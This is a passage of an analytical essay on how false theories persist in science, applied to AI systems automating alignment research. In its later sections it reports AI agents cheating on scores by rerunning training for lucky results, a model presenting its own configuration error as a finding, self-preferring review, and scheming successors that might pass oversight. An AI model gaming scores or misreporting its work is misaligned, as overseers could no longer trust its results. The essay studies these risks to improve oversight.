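Scientists in the model are replaced continuously, but the process is easier to follow in rounds. At the end of each round, all the tenured scientists leave and the students they promoted take over. If 20 percent of the first group hold the true theory and tests are weak, evaluators promote 44 percent of the true-theory candidates and 50.4 percent of the false-theory candidates. For every 100 candidates, 8.8 of the new scientists hold the true theory and 40.3 hold the false one, so the true theory's share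 falls to 18 percent. The table shows this share over five rounds.

| Round | Strong tests | Weak tests | Weak tests, no bias | Weak tests, higher start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% | 20% | 45% |
| 1 | 33% | 18% | 22% | 47% |
| 2 | 52% | 16% | 24% | 49% |
| 3 | 73% | 14% | 26% | 51% |
| 4 | 89% | 12% | 28% | 54% |
| 5 | 97% | 10% | 30% | 57% |

The economist Milton Friedman argued in 1953 that a shortage of experiments slows the weeding out of false theories but does not prevent it. The model without bias behaves this way. With bias, weak tests can make the true theory steadily lose supporters, and after ten rounds only 3 percent of the field holds it. The result also depends on the theory's initial support, since the same weak tests lead the field to the truth if 45 percent hold the true theory at the start.

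In *The Persistence of False Paradigms in Low-Power Sciences*, a summary for general readers, Michaillat writes that when power is low "even the slightest bias" may halt progress. That overstates the problem unless the tests are worthless. With the weak tests above, a bias of less than 5 percent does no harm. A bias of 6 percent stops only a theory that starts with less than about 6 percent of the field, though most new theories start that small.

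It is hard to say how weak real tests are. The 2017 paper subtracts the usual 5 percent significance level from the average power of studies in the social and behavioural sciences, 24 percent, to get a Youden index of 0.19. Arel-Bundock, Briggs and colleagues estimate that the median analysis in political science has a power of only about 10 percent. But both power figures are the chance that a study detects a real effect, while power in the model is the chance that a committee turns down a candidate with a false theory, after reading many studies and perhaps ignoring them. Akerlof and Michaillat do not measure that chance, or the bias, in any field.

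### Deaths cancel out

The rate of death and retirement, δ, appears in both growth rates and cancels when one is subtracted from the other. If a field stays the same size, more deaths mean more hiring, so the field arrives sooner at whichever theory it was already heading for. In the weak-test example, everyone who held the false theory at the start has died or retired after one round, yet the theory's share grows from 80 to 90 percent by the fifth round.

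In the model, most of the new generation learns the old idea from its advisers and gets tenure from people who believe it, whereas Planck expected the new generation to grow up with the new idea. Deaths alone don't correct the error if the survivors choose successors who agree with them. The result is an entrenched error, a false belief that a field keeps because the people who could correct it also believe it.

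Stronger tests can still rescue the true theory. When its share is σ, it starts to gain ground once power rises above

(1 − β)* = α + ε(1 − 2σ) / [1 + ε(1 − 2σ)].

In the example, power would have to rise from 55 to 61 percent if the improvement came at the start, and to 64 percent if it came after five rounds. Waiting makes the correction only a little harder, unless the true theory loses its last supporters. Then no test can help, because nobody is left to train students in that theory.

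Favouritism among supporters of the true theory helps less. Akerlof and Michaillat show in the working paper that it lowers the threshold σ* but can't remove it, because when these supporters are a tiny minority, they judge too few candidates. They also show that a false theory can win without any bias if its supporters train more students. With the weak tests above, 12 percent more would be enough. A theory could therefore beat a truer one by supplying more thesis topics.

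Bramoullé and Saint-Paul (2010), in *Research Cycles*, explain changes of direction without assuming bias or resistance. Their researchers divide their time between improving existing fields and founding new ones, and they want to do valuable work and be cited. Each further paper in a field is less valuable than the last, so people eventually leave. In the 2006 working paper, science moves in cycles if an hour spent founding fields attracts more than an hour of work on them in the next period. All the researchers are replaced each period, but the fields change because the good problems have been used up. A stronger desire for citations makes these cycles less likely, because it encourages people to found new fields all the time, but it can also create fads, in which a new field succeeds because everyone expects it to. The model doesn't include true or false theories, so it can't explain why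 a field stays wrong.

### Do scientists behave like this?

Many established scientists converted to evolution, plate tectonics and deep learning, contrary to the model's assumption that they never do. Akerlof and Michaillat say they are following Kuhn, but Kuhn thought that most scientists eventually convert. However, geology and machine learning changed when strong evidence arrived. Scientists have less reason to convert where tests are weak, which is where the model predicts that false theories can survive, so these cases don't show that the assumption fails there.

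The result is sensitive to small changes in the model's assumptions. In the working paper, Akerlof and Michaillat let some students adopt the theory their adviser rejects, and find that the trap disappears if enough of them do. In the weak-test example, one student in twenty in each camp is enough. More students then move toward the true theory than away from it, because the false theory starts with more students. The true theory's share rises only from 20 to 23 percent in five rounds, but eventually settles at about 91 percent.

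The model has no outsiders, since the field's own scientists train every candidate and decide every promotion. The outsiders Azoulay and colleagues studied mostly had careers elsewhere, so they didn't need tenure from anyone in the dead star's subfield. They still needed grants and favourable referees, and Akerlof and Michaillat say their model could also describe grant and refereeing decisions. Outsiders may therefore avoid bias in tenure decisions but still face it when they apply for grants or submit papers.

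How much outsiders help depends on how many there are. Suppose that in each round of the weak-test example, 5 percent of posts go to people the field neither trained nor chose, and half of these outsiders hold the true theory. The true theory then survives, but only as a minority view held by about 12 percent. If outsiders fill 10 percent of the posts, it becomes the majority view, held by about 86 percent.

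Akerlof and Michaillat suggest that bias could explain the changes seen after star scientists die, but their model fits this evidence only loosely. One death barely changes the mix of evaluators in a large field, so the model predicts almost no effect unless the star judged many of the candidates. The life scientists were also not choosing between two rival theories, and there is little evidence that surviving collaborators acted as biased evaluators.

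The model has only two theories in a single field, so a losing minority can't form a separate community, as neural network researchers did with their own conference, ICLR. Akerlof and Michaillat recognise that this can happen when they compare economics and sociology to separate jars of flour, in which different beliefs survive because neither group decides the other's promotions.

### The historical cases

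Akerlof and Michaillat illustrate the model with long-lasting errors that were all eventually corrected. They could not have used uncorrected ones, because nobody can list the false theories that a field still believes. They give no figures on who was promoted or why, so the cases can show that an error lasted but not that biased promotion preserved it.

Copernicus published his Sun-centred system in 1543, but it spread quickly only after Galileo's telescope revealed the moons of Jupiter and the phases of Venus in 1610. This fits the model, which predicts a long wait followed by a strong test. But three theories were competing, rather than two. The phases of Venus ruled out Ptolemy's system but were equally compatible with Copernicus's and Tycho Brahe's, the latter of which had the planets circling the Sun while the Sun circled the Earth.

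The working paper cites Lavoisier's oxygen theory as a case where strong tests worked, since precise weighing could distinguish it from the phlogiston theory. Few chemists held out for more than a decade. This quick shift supports the importance of tests, but it is too fast for a process in which only new recruits bring in the new theory.

In the 1830s the Paris physician Pierre Louis compared pneumonia patients bled in the first four days with patients bled later, and found a death rate 76 percent higher in the first group. Michaillat calls this an early randomised trial, but the journal article describes matched samples. Doctors bled both groups, so Louis tested the timing of bloodletting rather than whether to use it. John Hughes Bennett later reported no deaths among 105 patients treated without bleeding in Edinburgh, where more than a third had died when bleeding was standard.

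Doctors largely ignored such figures because they thought a good physician judged each patient individually. In 1942, a leading textbook still recommended local bloodletting for some patients. But according to the working paper, bloodletting had declined greatly during the nineteenth century because doctors adopted new theories about the causes of disease. The journal version omits this. A decline for that reason is hard to reconcile with the claim that only an increase in power can dislodge an entrenched error, unless the new theories changed how doctors judged one another.

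Radical mastectomy fits the model best. Surgeons removed the breast, the chest muscles beneath it and nearby lymph nodes, which left many survivors disabled. In 1961 George Crile published matched statistics from the Cleveland Clinic showing that patients lived no longer than after smaller operations. In 1968, 86 percent of breast cancer operations in the United States were still radical mastectomies. Trainees became surgeons by showing that they could perform the operation, so Crile's evidence had little bearing on who joined the profession. Leading surgeons also opposed a randomised trial, which confirmed Crile's result in 1981. The tenure test was weak because surgeons refused to use evidence they already had.

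In 1887 the Boston lawyer Uriel Crocker proposed a theory of underconsumption, arguing that an economy could produce more than people were able and willing to buy. A Harvard professor called the idea absurd, and economists ignored it until the Great Depression and Keynes's *General Theory* of 1936. Crocker trained no economists, so in the model his theory would not have spread even if every evaluator had been fair. Keynes was already one of the most prominent economists in the world, and his success may owe as much to his position as to the evidence of the Depression.

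## A lead alignment researcher who is copied and never leaves

In Akerlof and Michaillat's model, a false theory can last because its supporters train the next generation of researchers and decide who joins it. Some plans for making AI safe would give both jobs to AI systems. Several researchers have proposed that AI should eventually do most alignment research, which is the study of how to make AI systems reliably do what people intend.

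*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes one version of the plan, drawing on proposals by Jan Leike in 2022 and by Joe Carlsmith and Joshua Clymer in 2025. Developers first check that one generation of AI agents is not scheming, which means pursuing a hidden goal. These agents then help human researchers estimate the chance that the next generation is scheming. If the chance is low enough, developers deploy the new agents, which help assess their successors. Humans hand over more of the work at each step.

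Developers could give research agents their judgement by training them on the reasoning in a trusted researcher's papers, notes and reviews, and then run thousands of copies. Bowkis and colleagues discuss research agents in general, not ones trained to imitate a particular person, and nobody seems to have built this version. But such an imitated researcher would be an extreme kind of star scientist, who could write and review most of a field's papers and would never need to retire. Evidence from human fields applies to this case only by analogy.

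### How much alignment research AI already does

In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner reported in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* that AI agents could reduce ten known faults in small AI models, including deception, obeying disguised harmful requests, and sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken opinion). For each fault, five agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read a shared survey of the literature, proposed training methods, trained the faulty model with each method for about half an hour, and shared the results with each other. A separate program did the scoring, and Chen and colleagues kept one test for each fault hidden from the agents.

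For all ten faults, the agents' top-scoring method beat the untrained model on the hidden test. Anthropic reports that on deception, the agents closed 85 percent of the gap between the starting score and a perfect one, while human researchers closed 20 percent. Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, because the agents' figure is the best of about 150 attempts, while the 28 people who supplied the human ideas, all with experience in alignment research, could not revise an idea after seeing how it did.

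Earlier, Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave agents the problem of training a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. Nine agents worked for a total of 800 hours and cost about $18,000. Anthropic reports that they recovered 97 percent of the performance gap, where 100 percent would match a model trained on correct answers. Agents are also taking on more of the everyday work in AI laboratories. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that, of the research tasks they received that would take a person two to four hours, the company's agents completed 46 percent in October, up from 23 percent in March.

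Chen and colleagues studied only faults that existing tests can measure, and they warn that their results may not extend to research that is hard to check. Bowkis and colleagues think much alignment research is hard to check. Developers cannot safely put a powerful model in a position to do serious harm just to see whether it does, so they have to rely on indirect measures, such as tests of honesty, and judge how much evidence each one provides. Developers would want a copy of a researcher mainly for these judgements, since agents can already improve a score without copying anyone.

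### Which human mechanisms carry over

A famous opponent would hardly deter an AI system, which has no career to protect, but human researchers might still stay away. In the life sciences, outsiders' papers increased most after the deaths of well-funded stars, perhaps because newcomers had expected a large laboratory to get results before they did. Copies would be even harder to compete with. Chen and colleagues estimated that an agent costs about $4 an hour to run, compared with the $150 an hour they paid human researchers. A graduate student might sensibly avoid any question that thousands of cheap copies could answer first, as well as questions that the copies appeared to have answered but had not.

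AI agents can also follow an established approach without fearing its author. On sycophancy, 98 percent of the methods that Chen and colleagues' agents proposed followed the approach of a single earlier paper. On power seeking, 95 percent used the same family of methods. But on two other faults, the agents switched to a different family once it scored better. The experiment can't show what would make agents switch in a field without a trusted score.

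There is little evidence that the surviving colleagues of star scientists blocked outsiders after the stars died. Copies of a leader could protect an approach more effectively than colleagues do, even without intending to. A star's colleagues have their own training, other collaborators and some reasons to disagree, whereas copies of one model have the same weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how it responds. The copies' answers may still differ by chance or because they have read different documents. But if the original researcher misjudged something, a copy that reviews the work will probably misjudge it too.

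Bowkis and colleagues give the example of ten papers that all support the safety of a new model but share an unexamined assumption. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each paper has a 20 percent chance of being wrong. If the errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million. If instead all ten are wrong whenever the shared assumption is false, and it has a 20 percent chance of being false, the chance is 20 percent. Ten favourable reviews by copies of one researcher may therefore be little stronger evidence than one. Human reviewers also share biases, but they at least trained in different places.

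Sharing results has benefits too. When Chen and colleagues stopped their agents from reading one another's findings on sycophancy, the agents closed 17 percent of the gap instead of 23 percent, though this compares only single runs. Sharing would also help mistakes spread if the scores were unsound.

The selection of successors is the closest parallel. A senior scientist shapes the next generation by teaching students and voting on appointments, and an AI agent can write the data that train its successor. Chen and colleagues tried this with Claude Sonnet 5 and an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 found a set of roughly 2,400 training examples that brought the early version's score on an alignment audit to 65 percent, compared with 72 percent for the released version after Anthropic's full training.

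Sonnet 5 was correcting behaviour that an audit could measure, so the experiment does not show that agents pass on their opinions about research. But an imitated researcher in the same role might pass on its opinions by training its successors to treat the wrong evidence as proof of safety. In the weak-test example of Akerlof and Michaillat's model, the trap disappeared if one student in twenty adopted the theory their adviser rejected. Training data written by copies of one person could produce a smaller share of dissenters than that.

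An AI copy of a researcher would also never retire or die, and it might be less likely than the original to change its mind, unless it responded to later evidence as the original would have. Planck had accepted Boltzmann's statistical methods by 1900, but a system trained on Planck's writings up to 1896, and never updated, might have kept producing arguments against Boltzmann.

### Signs of narrowing in AI research

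Evidence on how widely AI explores comes from ordinary agents, not imitations of one person. In *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, Tang and Yang (2026) gave agents sets of five related papers and asked for new research ideas. Using five language models and five ways of organising the agents, they collected 219,655 ideas in 155 research areas, from pancreatic cancer to offshore wind power. They represented the meaning of each idea, and of each human paper from the same areas, as a list of numbers, then calculated the average distance between pairs. The average was 0.554 for the AI ideas and 0.599 for the human papers, so the AI ideas were 7.5 percent less spread out.

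Using a variety of models closed about a third of the gap, with ideas from two different models 0.570 apart on average. Copies of one researcher would vary less than different models do.

Nine in ten AI ideas introduced a new method, but only about one in ten included a research question that was absent from the starting papers. Keeping to existing questions is not necessarily a bad sign, since the life scientists who moved into the subfields of stars who had died also worked mostly on the central topics, though they drew on outside literature. Tang and Yang also found that the AI ideas stayed closer to the starting papers than did later human papers citing those starting papers. That comparison probably exaggerates the difference, because a paper on a different subject may cite a starting paper only in passing.

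Style may explain part of the difference in spread, since texts that one model writes to one template will look alike even if the ideas differ. Four of the five models were also fairly small, with freely available weights. But GPT-5.4, the only leading commercial model in the test, had the narrowest spread, 11 percent below the human papers, so a more capable model does not necessarily explore more widely.

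In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, a more recent study from the research group Epoch AI, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from the group's own work. None met the standard that Epoch expects of its employees. On research tasks, these models too reused existing ideas, and they relied on their first attempts. They also preferred their own output to better work by humans, which matters if copies are to review one another. The tasks and the standard came from a single organisation, so results might differ at other workplaces.

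A model can show this preference without any loyalty to itself. It may have learned to treat a certain style as good, and then write and grade by that standard. In other experiments, models have favoured their own answers, and those of closely related models, even after researchers adjusted for quality. Such a preference would act like the evaluators' bias in Akerlof and Michaillat's model.

In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) describe another Epoch test. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each had 3,000 GPU-hours to try to invent a training technique as good as one in a recent paper they had not seen. After an adjustment for slower training, Sol achieved 15 percent of the paper's gains, apparently by copying earlier methods. Fable 5 achieved none of them. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and their reports barely mentioned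 the existing work behind their methods. The test covered only one task, and Owen and Bye note that models are improving exceptionally fast.

Misreading an experiment may be a more serious weakness than a lack of originality. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that in a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set other models' output length limit too low, so 22 percent of the runs returned no answer. Astra then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. Epoch's staff caught the mistake, but a second copy of Astra might have misread the results the same way.

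### How long an error lasts

An invented example shows how much a leader's exit could matter. Suppose a field holds a false belief about which tests reveal scheming. While the leader is in charge, the field has a 2 percent chance each year of correcting the error. The leader has a 4 percent chance each year of leaving, after which the field's chance of correcting the error rises to 10 percent a year.

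With a constant rate, the average wait is one divided by the rate. If the leader never leaves, the error lasts 1 ÷ 0.02 = 50 years on average. If the leader can leave, the first period ends with either a correction or a departure. The combined rate is 6 percent a year, so this period lasts 1 ÷ 0.06 = 16.7 years on average. In two cases out of three (4 ÷ 6) the departure comes first, and the error then lasts another 1 ÷ 0.10 = 10 years on average. The total is

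16.7 + ⅔ × 10 = 23.3 years.

The chance that the error is still there after fifty years is 37 percent if the leader never leaves and 9 percent if the leader can leave.

Most of this benefit depends on correction becoming five times as fast after the departure, and nothing in the human evidence suggests so large a change. In the study of 452 deaths, the largest increase was 38 percent, for non-collaborators' papers that ranked in the top 1 percent by citations. If the correction rate rises by that proportion, from 2 to 2.76 percent a year, the error lasts 41 years instead of 50. The table adds two other cases.

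| Correction rate after the leader leaves | Average life of the error |
|---|---|
| 10% a year | 23 years |
| 2.76% a year (38% higher than before) | 41 years |
| 2.17% a year (rising in line with non-collaborators' papers overall) | 47 years |
| 1% a year (half the earlier rate) | 83 years |
| The leader never leaves | 50 years |

Even the 41-year figure is probably generous. It counts extra papers as extra corrections, but the newcomers seem to have redirected subfields more than they corrected them. In the fourth row, the leader was the person most likely to find the error, so the error lasts longer without them.

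### Why faster research does not shrink the damage

Copies could do research much faster than people, which could correct an error in fewer years without reducing the number of studies that rely on it. Suppose they complete ten years' worth of work in one year, and each year's worth of work still has a 2 percent chance of correcting the error. The correction then comes after 5 calendar years on average instead of 50, but those 5 years contain as much research as the 50 did. If each year's worth of work includes 200 studies that rely on the error, an average of 10,000 studies rely on it by the time of the correction at either speed.

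Faster research also removes most of the benefit of a leader's departure if leaders still leave after the same number of years. This table uses the more favourable assumption, that correction becomes five times as fast once the leader has gone.

| Speed of research | Leader's exit | Calendar years until correction | Years' worth of work by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Never | 50 | 50 |
| Human | 4% a year | 23 | 23 |
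| Ten times human | Never | 5 | 50 |
| Ten times human | 4% a year | 4.3 | 43 |
| Ten times human | 40% a year | 2.3 | 23 |

At ten times human speed, a leader who has a 4 percent chance of leaving each year is usually still there when the correction comes, so the departure saves little work. Leaders would have to leave ten times as often to restore the old benefit. Any term of office for an imitated researcher should therefore depend on the amount of work done rather than the number of years.

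The damage grows if some corrections can't be sped up. An error might be noticed only when a human reviewer has time to think, or when a model misbehaves after months of use. If all corrections depended on such events, the error would still last 50 calendar years, and 500 years' worth of work would build on it.

Bowkis and colleagues describe one way this dependence can build up. At present, human researchers mostly design the measures that agents try to improve. Once agents design the measures, a flaw in one of them will affect every later study that uses it. Researchers in other sciences can usually wait for later work to expose a mistake, but AI developers may deploy a dangerous model before that happens. The risk then depends on how many models they approve before the error is corrected. If faster research also brings new models sooner, correcting the error in less time does little to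 reduce that number.

### Retiring the copies

A developer can switch off an imitated researcher at any time, whereas a university cannot remove a tenured professor at will. The copies would therefore stay only if the developer chose to keep them. But the developer might base that choice on evaluations that the copies designed or reviewed. If the field looks successful by those evaluations, the developer has no obvious reason to replace the copies. Retraining has a similar limit, because if the copies have written most of the recent literature, new training data drawn from it will contain their errors.

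AI companies replace their models often, but this may not end a lead model's influence on its field. In the worked example, a departure helps only because correction speeds up afterwards. If the new model imitates the same researcher or learns from data its predecessor wrote, the rate of correction may stay the same, as it might when a professor's favourite student inherits the chair.

Developers could tell some of the copies to argue the other side. Evidence on whether such instructions work is mixed. All the agents in Tang and Yang's study had instructions to be original, and one system's instructions were to produce ideas "very innovative and unlike anything seen before". That system's ideas were the furthest of the five from the starting papers, but also, by a small margin, the most similar to one another.

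Chen and colleagues tried a stricter rule that let agents pursue only methods an AI judge rated sufficiently novel. The novelty rating of the winning method rose from 39 to 64 for sycophancy and from 42 to 66 for power seeking, well above the ratings of human ideas. In an open-ended audit, the more novel method did much better on power seeking but worse on sycophancy. Developers can evidently push agents away from their usual approach, but neither study tested whether a copy can find a mistake that its original could not.

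Someone also has to decide which side is right. In a scheme called debate, two AI agents argue opposite sides and a human judges the result. Bowkis and colleagues point out that the judge may still have to settle questions that experts disagree about. They add that existing schemes of this kind don't deal well with pieces of evidence that could all be wrong for the same reason.

Unlike a human incumbent, a copy has no career to defend, so it might drop a refuted idea more readily than its original. But training can introduce other biases. Bowkis and colleagues argue that if developers train agents to win human approval, the mistakes that remain will tend to be the ones humans don't notice. Agents working toward a score may also inflate it. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Most of it involved repeating training runs in the hope of a lucky result, which Epoch's models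 also did. A model trained to imitate a researcher might even reproduce some of that person's defensiveness, since its training material would include their replies to critics.

Keeping a leader also preserves expertise, and the evidence from human scientists supports copying for this reason. When star scientists died, their co-authors' output fell and did not recover. Immunologists lost most when the scientist who died had given criticism and advice. A copied researcher could give such help to everyone in the field for as long as they wanted it.

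But a copy could give advice without controlling the field. It could keep answering questions and criticising drafts after losing any say over which projects get computing time, which measures count as evidence of safety, or how developers train its successors. Death ends a scientist's advice and control together, so the studies of deaths can't show how a field would do with only the advice. Retirement sometimes comes closer to leaving only the advice, but nobody has isolated its effect.

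### Planned turnover in place of death

The simplest substitute for death is a fixed term. Suppose the leader in the worked example, working at human speed, must leave after exactly ten years. The error has an 82 percent chance of outlasting the term. The term cuts the error's average life from 50 years to 17 if the correction rate after the leader leaves is 10 percent a year, but only to 39 if it is 2.76 percent. Even if the leader left immediately, the average at the lower rate would be about 36 years. A short term therefore helps much less if the successors are only slightly better at finding the error.

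No study of human scientists has tested fixed terms. The influx of outsiders after stars' deaths indirectly supports them, though mainly for stars who died before 61. The influx was at least as large after long illnesses as after sudden deaths, so some warning does not seem to keep newcomers away. But a fixed term would give everyone years of warning, and a leader could use that time to choose a successor. Compulsory retirement at 70 is more like a fixed term, and there is no good evidence that abolishing it slowed American science, but retirement at that age is a poor guide to the effects of removing a leader in mid-career.

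Funders could instead leave the leader in place and reserve money for outsiders. A commenter on *Do Long-Lived Scientists Hold Back Their Disciplines?* suggested offering large, long-term grants in a star's niche that exclude the star and all of the star's collaborators. The commenter called this "very confrontational" and thought the star might try to block the newcomers' papers and other grants. The larger influx of outsiders after the deaths of well-funded stars makes the idea plausible. In Akerlof and Michaillat's model, the true theory recovered when outsiders filled 10 percent of the posts and half of those outsiders supported it. Neither result comes from a trial of reserved grants.

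For an imitated researcher, the equivalent would be to reserve computing time for human teams and for models that did not learn from the copies' work. These groups would need to be free to choose their own measures, or they would inherit any flaw in the leader's. Tang and Yang's results suggest that using a different language model adds only some variety, so the human teams may matter more.

The history of machine learning suggests that a test both sides accept can also change a field while its leaders are still working. Alignment researchers already have such tests for well-defined faults like sycophancy. They have nothing as decisive for scheming, so turnover among leaders may matter more there.

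Alignment researchers could test planned turnover much more directly than anyone can with human scientists. They could run the same research programme many times, plant a known error in its early papers, and replace the lead model at random times. Bowkis and colleagues suggest experiments that would provide much of the necessary setup. In one, agents work on problems that humans solved after the agents' training cutoff, so the right answer is known. In another, one team hides errors in a body of papers and a second team tries to find them. Using another copy as the successor in some runs and an unrelated model in others would separate the effect of replacing a leader from the effect of letting in an outsider.
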